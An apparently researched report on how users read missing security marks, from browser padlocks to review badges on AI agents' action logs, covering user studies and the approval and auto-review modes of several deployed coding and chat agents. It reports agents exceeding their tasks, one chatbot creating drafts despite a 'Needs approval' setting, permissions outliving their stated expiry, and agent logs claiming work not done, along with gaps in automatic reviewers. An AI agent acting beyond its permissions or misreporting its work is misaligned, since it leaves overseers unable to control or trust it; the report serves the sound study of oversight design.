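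None of the customers using their own accounts stopped when the padlock was missing, while 14 of 22 stopped at the warning. People playing a role behaved less securely than people using their own accounts, so experiments in which the money or data at risk isn't the participant's own call for caution. One participant also described ignoring the warning once the right picture appeared afterwards, so for that person a mark of approval outweighed an explicit warning.

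### A company name that vanished from the address bar

Some websites buy an extended validation certificate, which requires the issuer to check which legal entity runs the site. Browsers used to display the company's name beside the address of these sites. Most sites never had this badge, so its absence was suspicious only on a site that usually had it.

*The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google researchers, tested the effect of hiding the name. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid it from 1% of users on the standard release but still showed them the padlock and address. Another 1% served as the control group. Each group contained millions of browsers.

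Users behaved almost the same with and without the name. Both groups submitted about 43.5 forms per 100 page visits, and the 95% confidence interval includes a fall of at most 0.3. Users accepted Chrome's offer to fill in a saved payment card 55.5% of the time with the name and 55.9% without it. They also spent about the same time on the pages and closed them about as often. The one clear difference was that users who saw the name clicked that part of the address bar more often (on 0.25% of page loads, compared with 0.02%), perhaps by accident, since the name made a bigger target.

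The researchers also looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with such certificates. Users without the badge visited one of these sites 23% less often, a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. They also visited four other sites less often, but those differences were not significant after the correction. Some users may have stayed away because the name was missing, but the visit counts were not adjusted for how much each group browsed overall, so a slightly less active group could produce the same pattern.

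Users who carried on were not necessarily careless. The sites were genuine and had their usual addresses, and the name had vanished from every site at once, which suggests a browser change more than a fraud. The experiment can show that the missing name would protect very few people from a fake site that looked right in every other way, but it did not measure what users believed or how many of them noticed that the name was missing.

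Smaller studies suggest that people often don't notice these badges and rarely act on them when they do. Thompson and colleagues describe a laboratory test by Sobey and colleagues in which 28 participants did not notice the company badge in the Firefox browser. Half of them noticed a redesigned version, but only a few seemed to use it in their decisions. In Thompson and colleagues' own survey of 1,242 people, some participants saw a PayPal or HSBC login page with the wrong country beside the company's name. No more than 8% in any group mentioned it. In another survey by the same team, 85% of 1,180 participants identified a login page as Google's when its address belonged to tinyurl.com. These participants overlooked information that was on the screen, and missing information is probably harder to notice.

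### Shoppers who noticed, and shoppers who didn't

The padlock was far better known than the company name, and a later survey gives a more favorable picture of what people infer when the padlock is missing. In *It builds trust with the customers* (2022), von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, also at Google, showed 1,880 American Chrome users a picture of an unfamiliar online shop. The address bar had a padlock, a neutral settings icon or no icon. Participants said whether they would probably continue with an order and explained in their own words how they had judged the shop. The researchers then identified everyone who had mentioned the padlock or its absence.

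| Address bar | Would continue | Mentioned the padlock or its absence | Would continue, among those who mentioned it | Would continue, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 44% | 89% | 63% |
| Settings icon | 53% | 23% | 21% | about 63% |
| Nothing | 50% | 26% | 17% | 61% |

The "about 63%" follows from the other figures in its row. People who didn't mention the padlock were about equally willing to order regardless of what the address bar showed. Most of those who noticed the padlock was missing refused to order, so a missing indicator can produce strong distrust in the minority who notice it.

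A rough calculation separates the two failures. Suppose that 44% of people in every group pay attention to padlocks, as the first row suggests. When the padlock was missing, 26% mentioned its absence, so about two in five of the people who would have used the padlock did not mention that it was missing. Those who mentioned it account for about three-quarters of the fall in willingness to order. This calculation assumes that everyone who mentioned the missing padlock would also have mentioned the padlock if it had been there. It also takes their explanations at face value, though some may have distrusted the shop first and looked for a reason afterwards.

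It is unclear whether this was the right amount of distrust. A missing padlock is a good reason not to type in a card number, since others might be able to read it. But it is a poor guide to whether the shop is honest, because nearly all fraudulent sites that imitate real ones now use HTTPS too. Only 11% of participants thought the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing more. Among people who mentioned the padlock when it was present, those who misunderstood it were more likely to find the shop trustworthy (88%, compared with 75%). The padlock therefore gave false assurance about the shop's honesty, which nobody had checked.

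The distrust was also easy to undo. After participants saw a panel explaining that the connection was secure, 78% of those who had noticed the missing padlock said they would continue. The connection was secure, but the panel contained no evidence that the shop would deliver the goods.

A quarter of the survey respondents noticed a missing padlock, but none of the bank customers said they did, perhaps because the tasks differed. The survey asked people to judge an unfamiliar shop's trustworthiness, while the bank customers were logging in to a familiar site to finish a task. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues suspect that people think about the icon much less in ordinary browsing. Someone glancing at an agent's log to see whether the hotel is booked seems closer to the bank customers.

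### How Chrome moved the mark to insecure pages

Google's engineers cited the banking study when they set out to reverse the marking. In *Proposal*, written for the Chrome security team in December 2014, Palmer (2014) stated that people do not generally perceive "the absence of a warning sign". Pages loaded over plain HTTP, which has no encryption, had no warning, while an encrypted page with a minor fault could get one. Palmer pointed out that browsers were guaranteed to show no warning in exactly the case where there was no chance of security. An agent interface can have the same problem if it flags doubtful actions by tools that a reviewer covers but shows nothing beside actions by tools outside the permission system.

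Chrome made the change in steps.

| Date | Pages without encryption | Pages with encryption |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | No warning | Padlock |
| January 2017 | "Not secure" if the page asked for a password or card number | Padlock |
| July 2018 | "Not secure" on every page | Padlock and the word "Secure" |
| September 2018 | "Not secure" on every page | Padlock only |
| September 2023 | "Not secure" on every page | Neutral settings icon |

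Emily Schechter (2016), in *Moving towards a more secure web*, explained the slow pace by noting that users do not take a missing "secure" icon as a warning but also become blind to warnings that appear too often. (Emily Schechter worked on Chrome, and Stuart Schechter led the banking study.) Just over half of page loads in desktop Chrome were encrypted at the time, so marking the rest would have put warnings on nearly half of page loads. Palmer had suggested, purely for discussion, that browsers might leave secure pages unmarked once such pages made up more than 85% of use.

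In February, Schechter (2018) announced in *A secure web is here to stay* that Chrome would start marking every unencrypted page in July. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* confirms that the change reached all users with version 68. In May, Schechter (2018) explained in *Evolving Chrome's security indicators* that Google was removing marks from encrypted pages because it wanted to reach a point where "the default unmarked state is secure". According to the same post, Google also planned to introduce a red version of the warning in October, which would appear when someone typed data into an unencrypted page.

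The padlock itself lasted until 2023. Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) describes it as a remnant of the years when HTTPS was rare. In 2013, only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, but by 2023 it covered more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows. The post cites the finding that 11% of people understood the icon, and adds that FBI guidance warned people not to treat it as a sign that a site is safe. In a Google experiment begun in 2021, users shown a neutral icon opened the site's settings more often and did not express confusion.

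In their slides, Thompson and colleagues illustrated the case for this change with two dashboard lights, "check engine" and "engine OK". A driver would have to notice that the "engine OK" light had gone out, much as web users had to notice a missing padlock. Their paper recommends active warnings for suspicious sites over passive marks of approval.

Chrome ended up close to what this report calls flag-only marking. That does little harm in a browser, which can tell for every page whether the connection is encrypted, so a page without a warning has passed that check. If a developer copied the design for an agent without checking every action, most of the unmarked entries in the agent's log would be actions nobody had checked.

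The check also covers only the connection. In the discussion below Palmer's proposal, Christian Heutger objected that encryption doesn't show who runs a site, so people could still be defrauded over a secure connection. Palmer replied that a browser cannot determine that and should tell users as much of the truth as it can establish. That principle is sound, but Emily Schechter's 2018 post also encouraged users to expect a web that is safe by default and to wait for warnings. Someone who follows that advice could take an unmarked page as approval of the shop as well as the connection. The published results on the redesign cover people's understanding of the old icon and their clicks on the new one, but not how far they trust a dishonest shop that has no warning.

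In the 2022 survey, 6% of participants mentioned the absence of a warning when they explained their judgment in free-text answers. Others may have relied on the missing warning without thinking to write it down.

### A laboratory game where nobody could miss the blank

Browser studies don't separate people who overlook a missing indicator from people who notice it is missing but infer too little from that. Jin, Luca and Martin's 2021 disclosure game isolates the second problem, because its players had nothing else to look at. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was higher.

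Senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones. If both players had followed the economists' argument that silence is bad news, receivers would have treated silence as a 1, and every sender with a higher number would have revealed it. Receivers knew that silence was a bad sign but still guessed too high on average. Senders predicted these guesses fairly accurately, so hiding a low number was a sensible choice. Receivers became more skeptical when they got repeated feedback about the true numbers.

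The right amount of skepticism depends on what senders do. If they hid every 1 and 2 and revealed the rest, the hidden numbers would average 1.5, so a guess of 1 would be too skeptical and a guess of 2 too trusting. Receivers can learn what senders do only from experience, so feedback matters a lot.

Every sender in the game had a number to reveal, but an agent's action without a badge may have no check result to show. Users could therefore be even less suspicious of a missing badge than the receivers were of a missing number, and in many cases this would be justified.

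### Signed commits and a blank that users can fill in

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, offers a way to remove some of this ambiguity. Programmers save their work in sets of changes called commits. Each commit has an author's name and email address, but anyone can type in any name. To prove that a commit is genuine, its author can sign it with a private cryptographic key. GitHub gives a signed commit a "Verified" badge if it can confirm the signature and an "Unverified" label if it cannot. This marking is two-sided for signed commits, but commits without a signature have no mark by default.

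An unsigned commit with no label is suspicious if its supposed author always signs, but not if the author never does. Most readers don't know the author's habits. Programmers who always sign can turn on GitHub's optional vigilant mode, which also marks unsigned commits under their name as "Unverified", so that an impostor's unsigned commit gets a visible label instead of a blank.

With this label, readers can no longer tell a missing signature from one that failed. Because vigilant mode is optional, a programmer who turns it on and almost always signs may have one forgotten commit labeled "Unverified", while unsigned commits by someone who leaves it off and never signs stay blank. A reader who went by the labels alone could trust the less careful programmer more. Whether readers do this is a guess, since vigilant mode is a product feature and not an experiment. The "Verified" badge also concerns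 only who made the commit, so bad code can have one.

### From one missing badge to a log full of blanks

Overlooking a missing badge and reading it as approval are different errors, though both can leave a user too confident. A user who doesn't notice the blank will trust the action as much as in a log without badges, and one who notices but reacts too weakly will trust it slightly less. Only a user who reads the blank as approval would trust the action more.

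The browser studies found little sign of that last error. When a mark of approval disappeared, people's willingness to continue fell or stayed about the same. However, all the participants had been browsing for years, so none of these studies had a comparison group that had never seen the marks. The headline experiments did have one, and people who saw both "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps were less willing to share unmarked headlines than people who saw no stamps.

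Those participants could notice a missing stamp more easily than web users can. Stamps covered 24 of their 32 headlines, so the other eight stood out, while a web user sees one page at a time and has to remember what is missing. An agent's log lists its actions together, which makes missing badges easier to notice, but only if badges are common. In the Lisbon log, with one badge and three blanks, the reviewed payment looks unusual. If 97 of 100 actions had badges, a user would be much more likely to spot the three without them. This is an inference from the browser and headline studies, which did not test logs.

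Agent logs also contain text, which can make a missing signal seem harmless. Of the 25 bank customers using their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords beneath a notice that attributed the missing picture to an upgrade. A line such as "review skipped, service busy" beside a payment might have the same effect. It would show users that the review was skipped, but it would also give them a reason to stop worrying about it.

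## Studies of people supervising agents

No published experiment appears to have randomly placed review marks on some of an agent's actions and measured how much people trust the unmarked ones. The evidence on agents is therefore indirect, drawn from surveys, interviews, and experiments that varied who approved actions or how an interface displayed finished work. These studies help show whether users treat a prompt as a warning and whether visible signs of checking make them overconfident.

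In the largest related experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a personal dilemma with a flattering chatbot that had either no label or one of three warnings. Warnings that mentioned the flattery lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. Each label covered the entire chatbot, so the experiment could not show whether people trust unlabeled parts more when other parts carry a warning.

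### Whether an approval prompt works as a warning

In Yan's experiment, 113 people supervised an agent's scripted day. It compared three ways of deciding which actions raise a prompt. One group allowed or denied each of the 18 actions. For the second group, an automatic reviewer let 8 actions run and sent the other 10 to the user. The third group set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, and got a prompt when the rule was "ask".

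The automatic reviewer sent all seven overreach actions to the user and let through only actions that were part of the assigned task. Its prompts were therefore a much stronger sign of trouble than prompts that appeared for every action.

| | Approval of every action | Automatic reviewer | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
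| Share of prompts that concerned overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Participants had some reason to treat the reviewer's prompts as warnings, because the instructions said the assistant would go ahead on its own when an action seemed to fit the request and check with them when it had doubts. If an action seemed 50% likely to be overreach when every action raised a prompt, it should have seemed 79% likely when the reviewer raised it, to someone who knew the shares in the table.

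Yet people approved slightly more overreach when the prompts came from the reviewer, as they did for six of the seven overreach actions. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign of the drop that a warning should have produced. The published completion rates imply that participants allowed about 89% of the legitimate actions the reviewer sent them, so they weren't simply approving everything. They seem to have judged each action by its description and given little weight to the reviewer's decision to single it out.

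This weakens one explanation of false assurance, which is that people take an action as safe because it raised no prompt. That inference requires believing that prompts indicate risk, and these participants behaved as if they did not believe this. They could still have trusted unprompted actions because Yan's interface marked them as handled automatically, which could suggest that someone had taken care of them. The same wording appeared when a user's "allow" rule let an action through, even though nobody had examined that particular action.

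Yan did not measure trust in the actions that the reviewer passed. A final screen asked participants whether they were fine with each action that had run, but the paper does not report their answers. The answers would have revealed little about false assurance anyway, because all eight actions deserved to pass. A test of false assurance would have to include some bad actions among those the reviewer passed.

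People who wrote their own rules approved the most overreach. Their "ask" rules triggered a prompt whenever an action fell into a category they had chosen, such as spending, so a prompt didn't indicate that anything looked wrong. They may also have felt safer because they had set the rules, but the experiment can't show this. Their "never" rules had already blocked 31 overreach actions, so more permissive participants received a disproportionate share of the remaining prompts. That explains only part of the difference, because the approval rate would still have been 58% if participants had been asked about those 31 actions and refused them all.

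Assignment to this group was also only partly random, because 19 of its 35 members joined later, when Yan was recruiting only for this group. Among the 94 participants assigned at random, people with their own rules still blocked less overreach, 25 percentage points below approval of every action and 19 points below the automatic reviewer. The late recruits don't affect the comparison between the other two groups.

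Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. Between 84% and 100% of participants asked let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which went beyond the task but would bother few people. Excluding that action, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as in the table. Participants also had no money or private data at stake.

Other approvals are harder to excuse because they contradicted what participants had said before the task about which actions an assistant should never take. Among people with their own rules, 56 of the overreach prompts concerned an action the person had ruled out, and they approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details. People in all three groups gave high ratings of control, so those ratings would not have revealed that one group was letting through far more overreach.

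### Clearer displays and confidence in wrong answers

Many users look at an agent's work only after the agent has finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check such work, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that operates a web browser.

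In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. In one task, an order for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries, the agent's log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the browser showed only two. Nobody had checked that line of the log. The participant apparently trusted it because it indicated success, much as a reader of the Lisbon log might trust the word "done".

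Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. One participant decided, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not using the official website, so a "source not checked" mark would have given this person no new information.

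The second study tested three ways of summarizing finished work. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is rough because each display came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A plausible sequence of steps can therefore lead people to trust a wrong answer even when nothing indicates that anyone reviewed those steps.

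For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a clearer display and tested it on 12 new people. The display listed the task's requirements, with a green check mark beside those the agent had met, a yellow question mark beside those whose status was unknown and a red X beside those the evidence contradicted. It also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

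| | Ordinary log | Clearer display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they accepted a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The clearer display helped participants find errors faster, but it improved accuracy by only two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

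The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary log, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, and that doubt might have led some of them to check again. With the clearer display, they felt about equally sure in both cases.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks may be partly responsible. One participant complained that the marks made the system look "100% confident". The researchers had placed them by hand, following the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green mark. The display also had a visible "unknown" state, but it could not help when the agent was confident and wrong.

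This is some of the best evidence from agent studies that visible marks can create unearned confidence, but it has clear weaknesses. The new display also added highlights and links, which could have had the same effect. Participants accepted only 11 wrong answers with each display, and the confidence interval for the increase ranges from almost zero to very large. Participants also rated whole answers, so the ratings can't show whether the marks changed how they viewed the unmarked parts.

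Two participants were suspicious when the list of assumptions was short or empty. They knew that an agent has to make assumptions, so they worried that the overview had left something out. Agent users may be suspicious of a missing review mark only if they know that the action should have had one.

### Evidence that a tool selects for the user

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) also found that people were more confident when they had help with checking. Their tool picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer, reopens them with the agent's search settings and highlights the relevant parts. Fourteen people from a research university each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and corrected any errors they found. They had the tool for four answers and an ordinary list of source links for the other four. They could open the agent's full log throughout.

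Participants who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 seconds without it. They submitted the right answer 82.1% of the time with the tool and 75.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale.

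Some of that extra confidence may have been justified, since people could inspect the evidence directly. The average combines correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't show whether people became more confident in their mistakes. However, Zhang and colleagues observed that some participants accepted the agent's answer after checking only whether it had taken the expected steps, not whether it had done them correctly.

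The tool that selects evidence found 86.3% of the pages that the researchers had labeled by hand as relevant, so it missed about one in seven. A user who looks only at the selected pages can't tell whether an omitted page is irrelevant or the tool missed it. In 54 of 56 trials with the tool, participants went to the selected pages immediately after reading the answer. In half of the trials they got right, they never left the tool, compared with 2 of 42 when they had only the ordinary links.

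This reliance would make an omission serious, but the study did not test whether people overlooked errors on pages that the tool had left out. Participants may also have checked more carefully than they would have at home, because a researcher watched each session and had asked for correct answers. The tasks came in a fixed order in a single session, so the study can't show whether people would rely on the tool more as they got used to it.

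### Errors that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, flawed code that passed the automated checks, or flawed code that failed them. People readily identified flawed code when it failed visibly, but they often missed flaws that caused no visible failure and were still confident in their judgment.

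People seem to have moved on because they saw no failure message beside the agent's code, which would be the reliance on silence that alarm researchers measure. But programmers also learn from a visible failure that there is something to find, and perhaps where. To separate the two effects, a study would need another group who saw the same hidden flaw without knowing of any checks. If that group missed it just as often, the lack of a failure message would not be what misled people.

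Dissanayake and colleagues report that some participants tested the code in ways that could not have revealed the flaw, and that others saw evidence of it and misread it. These participants missed the flaw even though they checked, so assuming that someone else had already checked clearly doesn't explain every failure.

A mark of approval can replace a user's own checking more directly. In the university course described in *Verified, not generated* (2026), students used an "expert-verified" label on AI-written study materials as a shortcut for judging them. They trusted a verifier they knew from tutorials, so they might have trusted an anonymous reviewer's label less. The paper warns that such a label can remain after the checking has become superficial, for example because the material has grown faster than the time available to review it. An agent's review badge could have the same problem.

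### What users report about safeguards and care

Salerno and colleagues surveyed software practitioners about safeguards. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 55.1% said they were more likely to grant a request when safeguards constrained risky actions, and 82.2% said the same about a controlled or isolated environment.

These answers fit the conjecture that visible protection raises trust even in the parts of a system it doesn't cover. However, the question was about requests the user could see, not actions that ran unmarked, and a safeguard doesn't have to involve review marks. The answers show that practitioners take protection into account, but not that anyone overestimates how much of the agent's work it covers.

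About a third of the same respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true figure is higher, since people tend not to notice or admit this. One of the 18 practitioners they interviewed before the survey had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones. This loss of care could easily extend to actions that raise no request, but the survey didn't cover those.

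In two interviews, practitioners treated a missing signal as a reason to look more closely. One steps in whenever an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. Another refused several of an agent's requests and found it "pretty bizarre" that the agent then stopped asking and kept working. Both had a specific reason to expect the signal. Someone glancing at a log for the first time has no such expectation, so these experienced users are a poor guide to what most people would infer.

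These figures are all self-reports, which can differ greatly from what people do. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but 20.6% said they approved requests by default. *Are You Sure?* (2026) reports an even larger gap among people facing deceptive agents. In that study, 75.9% said they check an AI's work, but only 8.6% perceived a risk in the basic test.

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, came closer to the problem of unchecked work by asking users how far they trusted an AI tool's summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Their tool, CoSLR, uses language models to help researchers review the scientific literature, and stops at several points until the user approves a search strategy or a selection of papers. After about 15 minutes with it, 63 people, mostly students and researchers, rated their trust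 on a five-point scale. Twenty-two (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, another 22 chose the midpoint and 19 chose 1 or 2.

About a third of the participants were ready to trust text that nobody had verified, in a tool that repeatedly asked for their approval. The study doesn't show whether the checkpoints reassured them, because nobody used a version without checkpoints. The wording is also ambiguous, since someone who had just approved the search and the papers could have understood "additional" to mean checking beyond their own.

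People who trusted unchecked output more also expected to save more time (correlation 0.30). Since nobody had completed a full review, Islam and colleagues suspect that both answers partly reflect general enthusiasm for AI. This is a good reason not to attribute a single trust rating to the interface.

### Habit, fatigue, haste and missing information

A user who never opens an unmarked line may believe that someone reviewed it. The user may also have stopped looking after a month without problems, be tired of prompts, or have a deadline. Observing the user's behavior doesn't reveal which explanation is right, and neither do high approval rates in real products.

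Habit is the hardest of these to separate from trust in marks, because both can come from good experience. One of the 12 regular AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked carefully at first and stopped once the system was "doing a good job". In Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times. This is partly sensible, since a good record is evidence about an agent. People would also become less watchful in this way if the log had no marks.

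Fatigue depends on how much work the system requires of people. Yan's results don't fit a simple fatigue explanation, because the participants who answered the most prompts approved the least overreach. But the session took about 11 minutes, too short to reproduce weeks of interruptions. Haste can affect even people who have never used the agent before. A practitioner with three hours left to deliver some code told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." That person would presumably have ignored a "not reviewed" label too.

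In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs. Their supervision helped avoid some of the manipulation, but their attention narrowed to the path the agent had chosen, and they became less aware of the manipulative designs around it. They could therefore miss a problem without having formed any belief about whether someone had checked for it.

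Sometimes the information needed to spot a problem isn't on the screen. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless unless the user remembers what went into the file.

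Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four interfaces. With only a short description of the action, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The rate was 43.3% when they could also see the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when they had the user's original instructions and a full log as well. It was 24.2% with a summary that linked the earlier steps to the request, though the difference between the summary and the log could be due to chance.

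Approval of unsafe requests fell by more than 20 points between the plain prompt and the full log. Review marks didn't cause this fall, because none of these interfaces showed a verdict on whether the request was safe. Many people had apparently approved unsafe requests because they couldn't see what was wrong with them. Approval of harmless requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 87.5%, which suggests that a little of the improvement came from people being more cautious in general.

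Users also have their own ideas about which actions deserve attention. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent, and their trust depended on whether an action was irreversible and whether other people would see it. Such a user might open an unmarked payment and ignore an unmarked file search, regardless of how other actions in the log are marked. An average over all unmarked actions could therefore hide a strong effect of missing marks on the kinds of action users have no opinion about.

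The table sets out what should distinguish these causes. Its predictions follow from the explanations above, and no study has tested them together.

| Why a user doesn't catch a bad unmarked action | What should make it worse | Would it happen in a log without marks or prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on other actions suggest that someone checked this one | An exaggerated idea of coverage | No |
| Habit | A long run of success | Yes |
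| Fatigue from prompts | Frequent needless prompts | No |
| Haste | A deadline | Yes |
| Narrowed attention | Following the agent's chosen path closely | Yes |
| Missing information | Consequences that depend on earlier steps | Yes |

Randomly assigning marks would spread habit, haste and missing information evenly across the groups, which surveys can't do. Fatigue is harder to rule out, because a group that sees more prompts also has more work to do. If that group overlooked more unmarked actions, its members could be tired rather than reassured by the missing marks.

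These causes can also reinforce each other. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed had relied on an AI until it cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". An automatic reviewer that quietly blocks most obvious failures would protect users from harm but remove many of the experiences that remind them to check. Users could then become less careful without ever noticing the reviewer's marks, and the mistakes left for them to catch would be those the reviewer missed.

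## What deployed agents show their users

Each company decides what its users see when an automatic reviewer passes an action, blocks it or never examines it. The products below mostly show only the blocks. These displays can change within weeks, so each description includes a date where the sources allow one.

### Claude Code

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* is the reference page for the settings that control when Claude Code asks its user for permission. The page is undated, but it covers versions up to 2.1.261 and describes auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user, as the default on three of Anthropic's plans. Anthropic made auto mode the default on those plans in August 2026, so the page describes the product from about that month or later.

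A bar in the terminal shows the current mode, for example "manual mode on", "auto mode on" or "bypass permissions on". The label applies to the whole session, so someone who scrolls back through the log may have to remember which mode was on when the agent took a particular action.

Users see fewer signals about individual actions. In manual mode, a prompt shows what the agent is about to do and then the user's options, according to Anthropic's guide to permissions. In auto mode, a blocked action triggers a notification and appears in a list called "Recently denied", where the user can retry it with their own approval. The reference page describes no mark for actions that the reviewer passed or for those that skipped the reviewer, such as edits in the working folder. Both modes therefore use flag-only marking. Bypass mode also removes nearly all the prompts.

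If the reviewer fails to return a usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action without showing a notification or adding the denial to the list. This is safe in itself, because the action doesn't run, but a user who counts denials to judge how the agent is behaving would undercount them.

The mode label can be wrong too. A user can follow a session running on their computer from Anthropic's website or phone app, where a menu shows the session's mode. According to Anthropic, the session never reports bypass mode to the website, so the menu doesn't change when someone switches to that mode at the terminal. It could still read "Manual" while the agent runs almost everything without asking. A person checking by phone would see no prompts and, unless they remembered the switch, would have good reason to think that the agent had done nothing that needed approval.

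Claude Code has a "not reviewed" label, but it is attached to work that one agent hands to another. When a subagent finishes its part of a task, the reviewer examines the subagent's full history. If a separate safety check refuses the request for that review, Claude Code adds a warning to the results that the work is unreviewed and should be treated as untrusted. The results go to the main agent, and users may know much less about what happened. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that "you can't really perceive" what subagents are doing.

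Anthropic's announcements could also lead users to overestimate coverage. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that auto mode "routes each tool call through a classifier", its name for the reviewer, but the reference page lists several kinds of action that never reach the classifier. A user who had read only the announcement would assume that every unmarked line had been reviewed, which creates false assurance under flag-only marking. The error matters more for edits than for reads, because an edit can be wrong without being dangerous.

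Users can bring back prompts for the actions they care about. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how to write a rule that always forces a prompt, for example before the agent sends code to a shared repository. A user can also tell the agent not to send anything until they have looked at it. The reviewer enforces such instructions, but it can lose them when the software condenses a long conversation. The user might then take the continued silence to mean that the instruction still holds.

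### Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent starts without network access and is usually limited to the current project, while a separate policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval. Users can have an automatic reviewer handle those requests, but this option was off by default when Michael and Roesner tried Codex in May and June 2026.

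OpenAI describes what happens when auto-review is on, in a page that predates a new version released around the start of August 2026. The agent carries on if the reviewer approves its request. Denied actions go into a list titled "Auto-review Denials", which holds up to ten recent denials for each conversation. The user can approve a listed action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse. After three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex shows a warning and stops.

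This is also flag-only marking, since the page describes no equivalent list of passed actions. The reviewer returns a reason with its decision, so Codex has the information needed to show which actions passed.

OpenAI has published an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and passed | 713 |
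| Reviewed and denied, after which the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewed and denied, after which the agent asked the user | 3 |

Of the 9,993 actions without a denial, only 7% had been reviewed. With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have gone to the user, but with the reviewer on, the agent stopped to ask only three times. This saves the user a great deal of work, but the user no longer sees which actions crossed the sandbox boundary, because they run like any others.

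### ChatGPT and the Claude apps

Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, its desktop companion Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and Codex. They set up new accounts and, where the product allowed it, gave each agent access to something such as a test Gmail account or a folder. They requested tasks under every available setting, then withdrew the access to check whether the agent lost it. The products tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave decisions to software that users could barely see or control.

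In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval every time it took an action that had a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. They found no permissions to set in agent mode, which works through a remote browser. A user who had learned in chat mode that opening Gmail always triggers a request could easily misread the lack of one in agent mode.

The Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even under the setting "Needs approval". Nothing on the page showed this, and the only trace was a record in the browser's developer console that the draft required no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on July 2. An unsent draft does little damage, but the setting's name gives users an unusually strong reason to believe that nothing happened if they saw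 no prompt. They also could not turn the behavior off without disconnecting the tool.

When Claude Cowork asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning implied that the permission would end when the user started a new task. But the old session kept the permission and could use it again if the user reopened that session. The researchers found no way to revoke it inside the app. A user who returned to an old session might therefore assume that a deletion without a prompt was harmless, when it ran under a permission they thought had expired.

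These descriptions may already be out of date. On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. An automatic reviewer would then replace approval prompts for many people who never write code.

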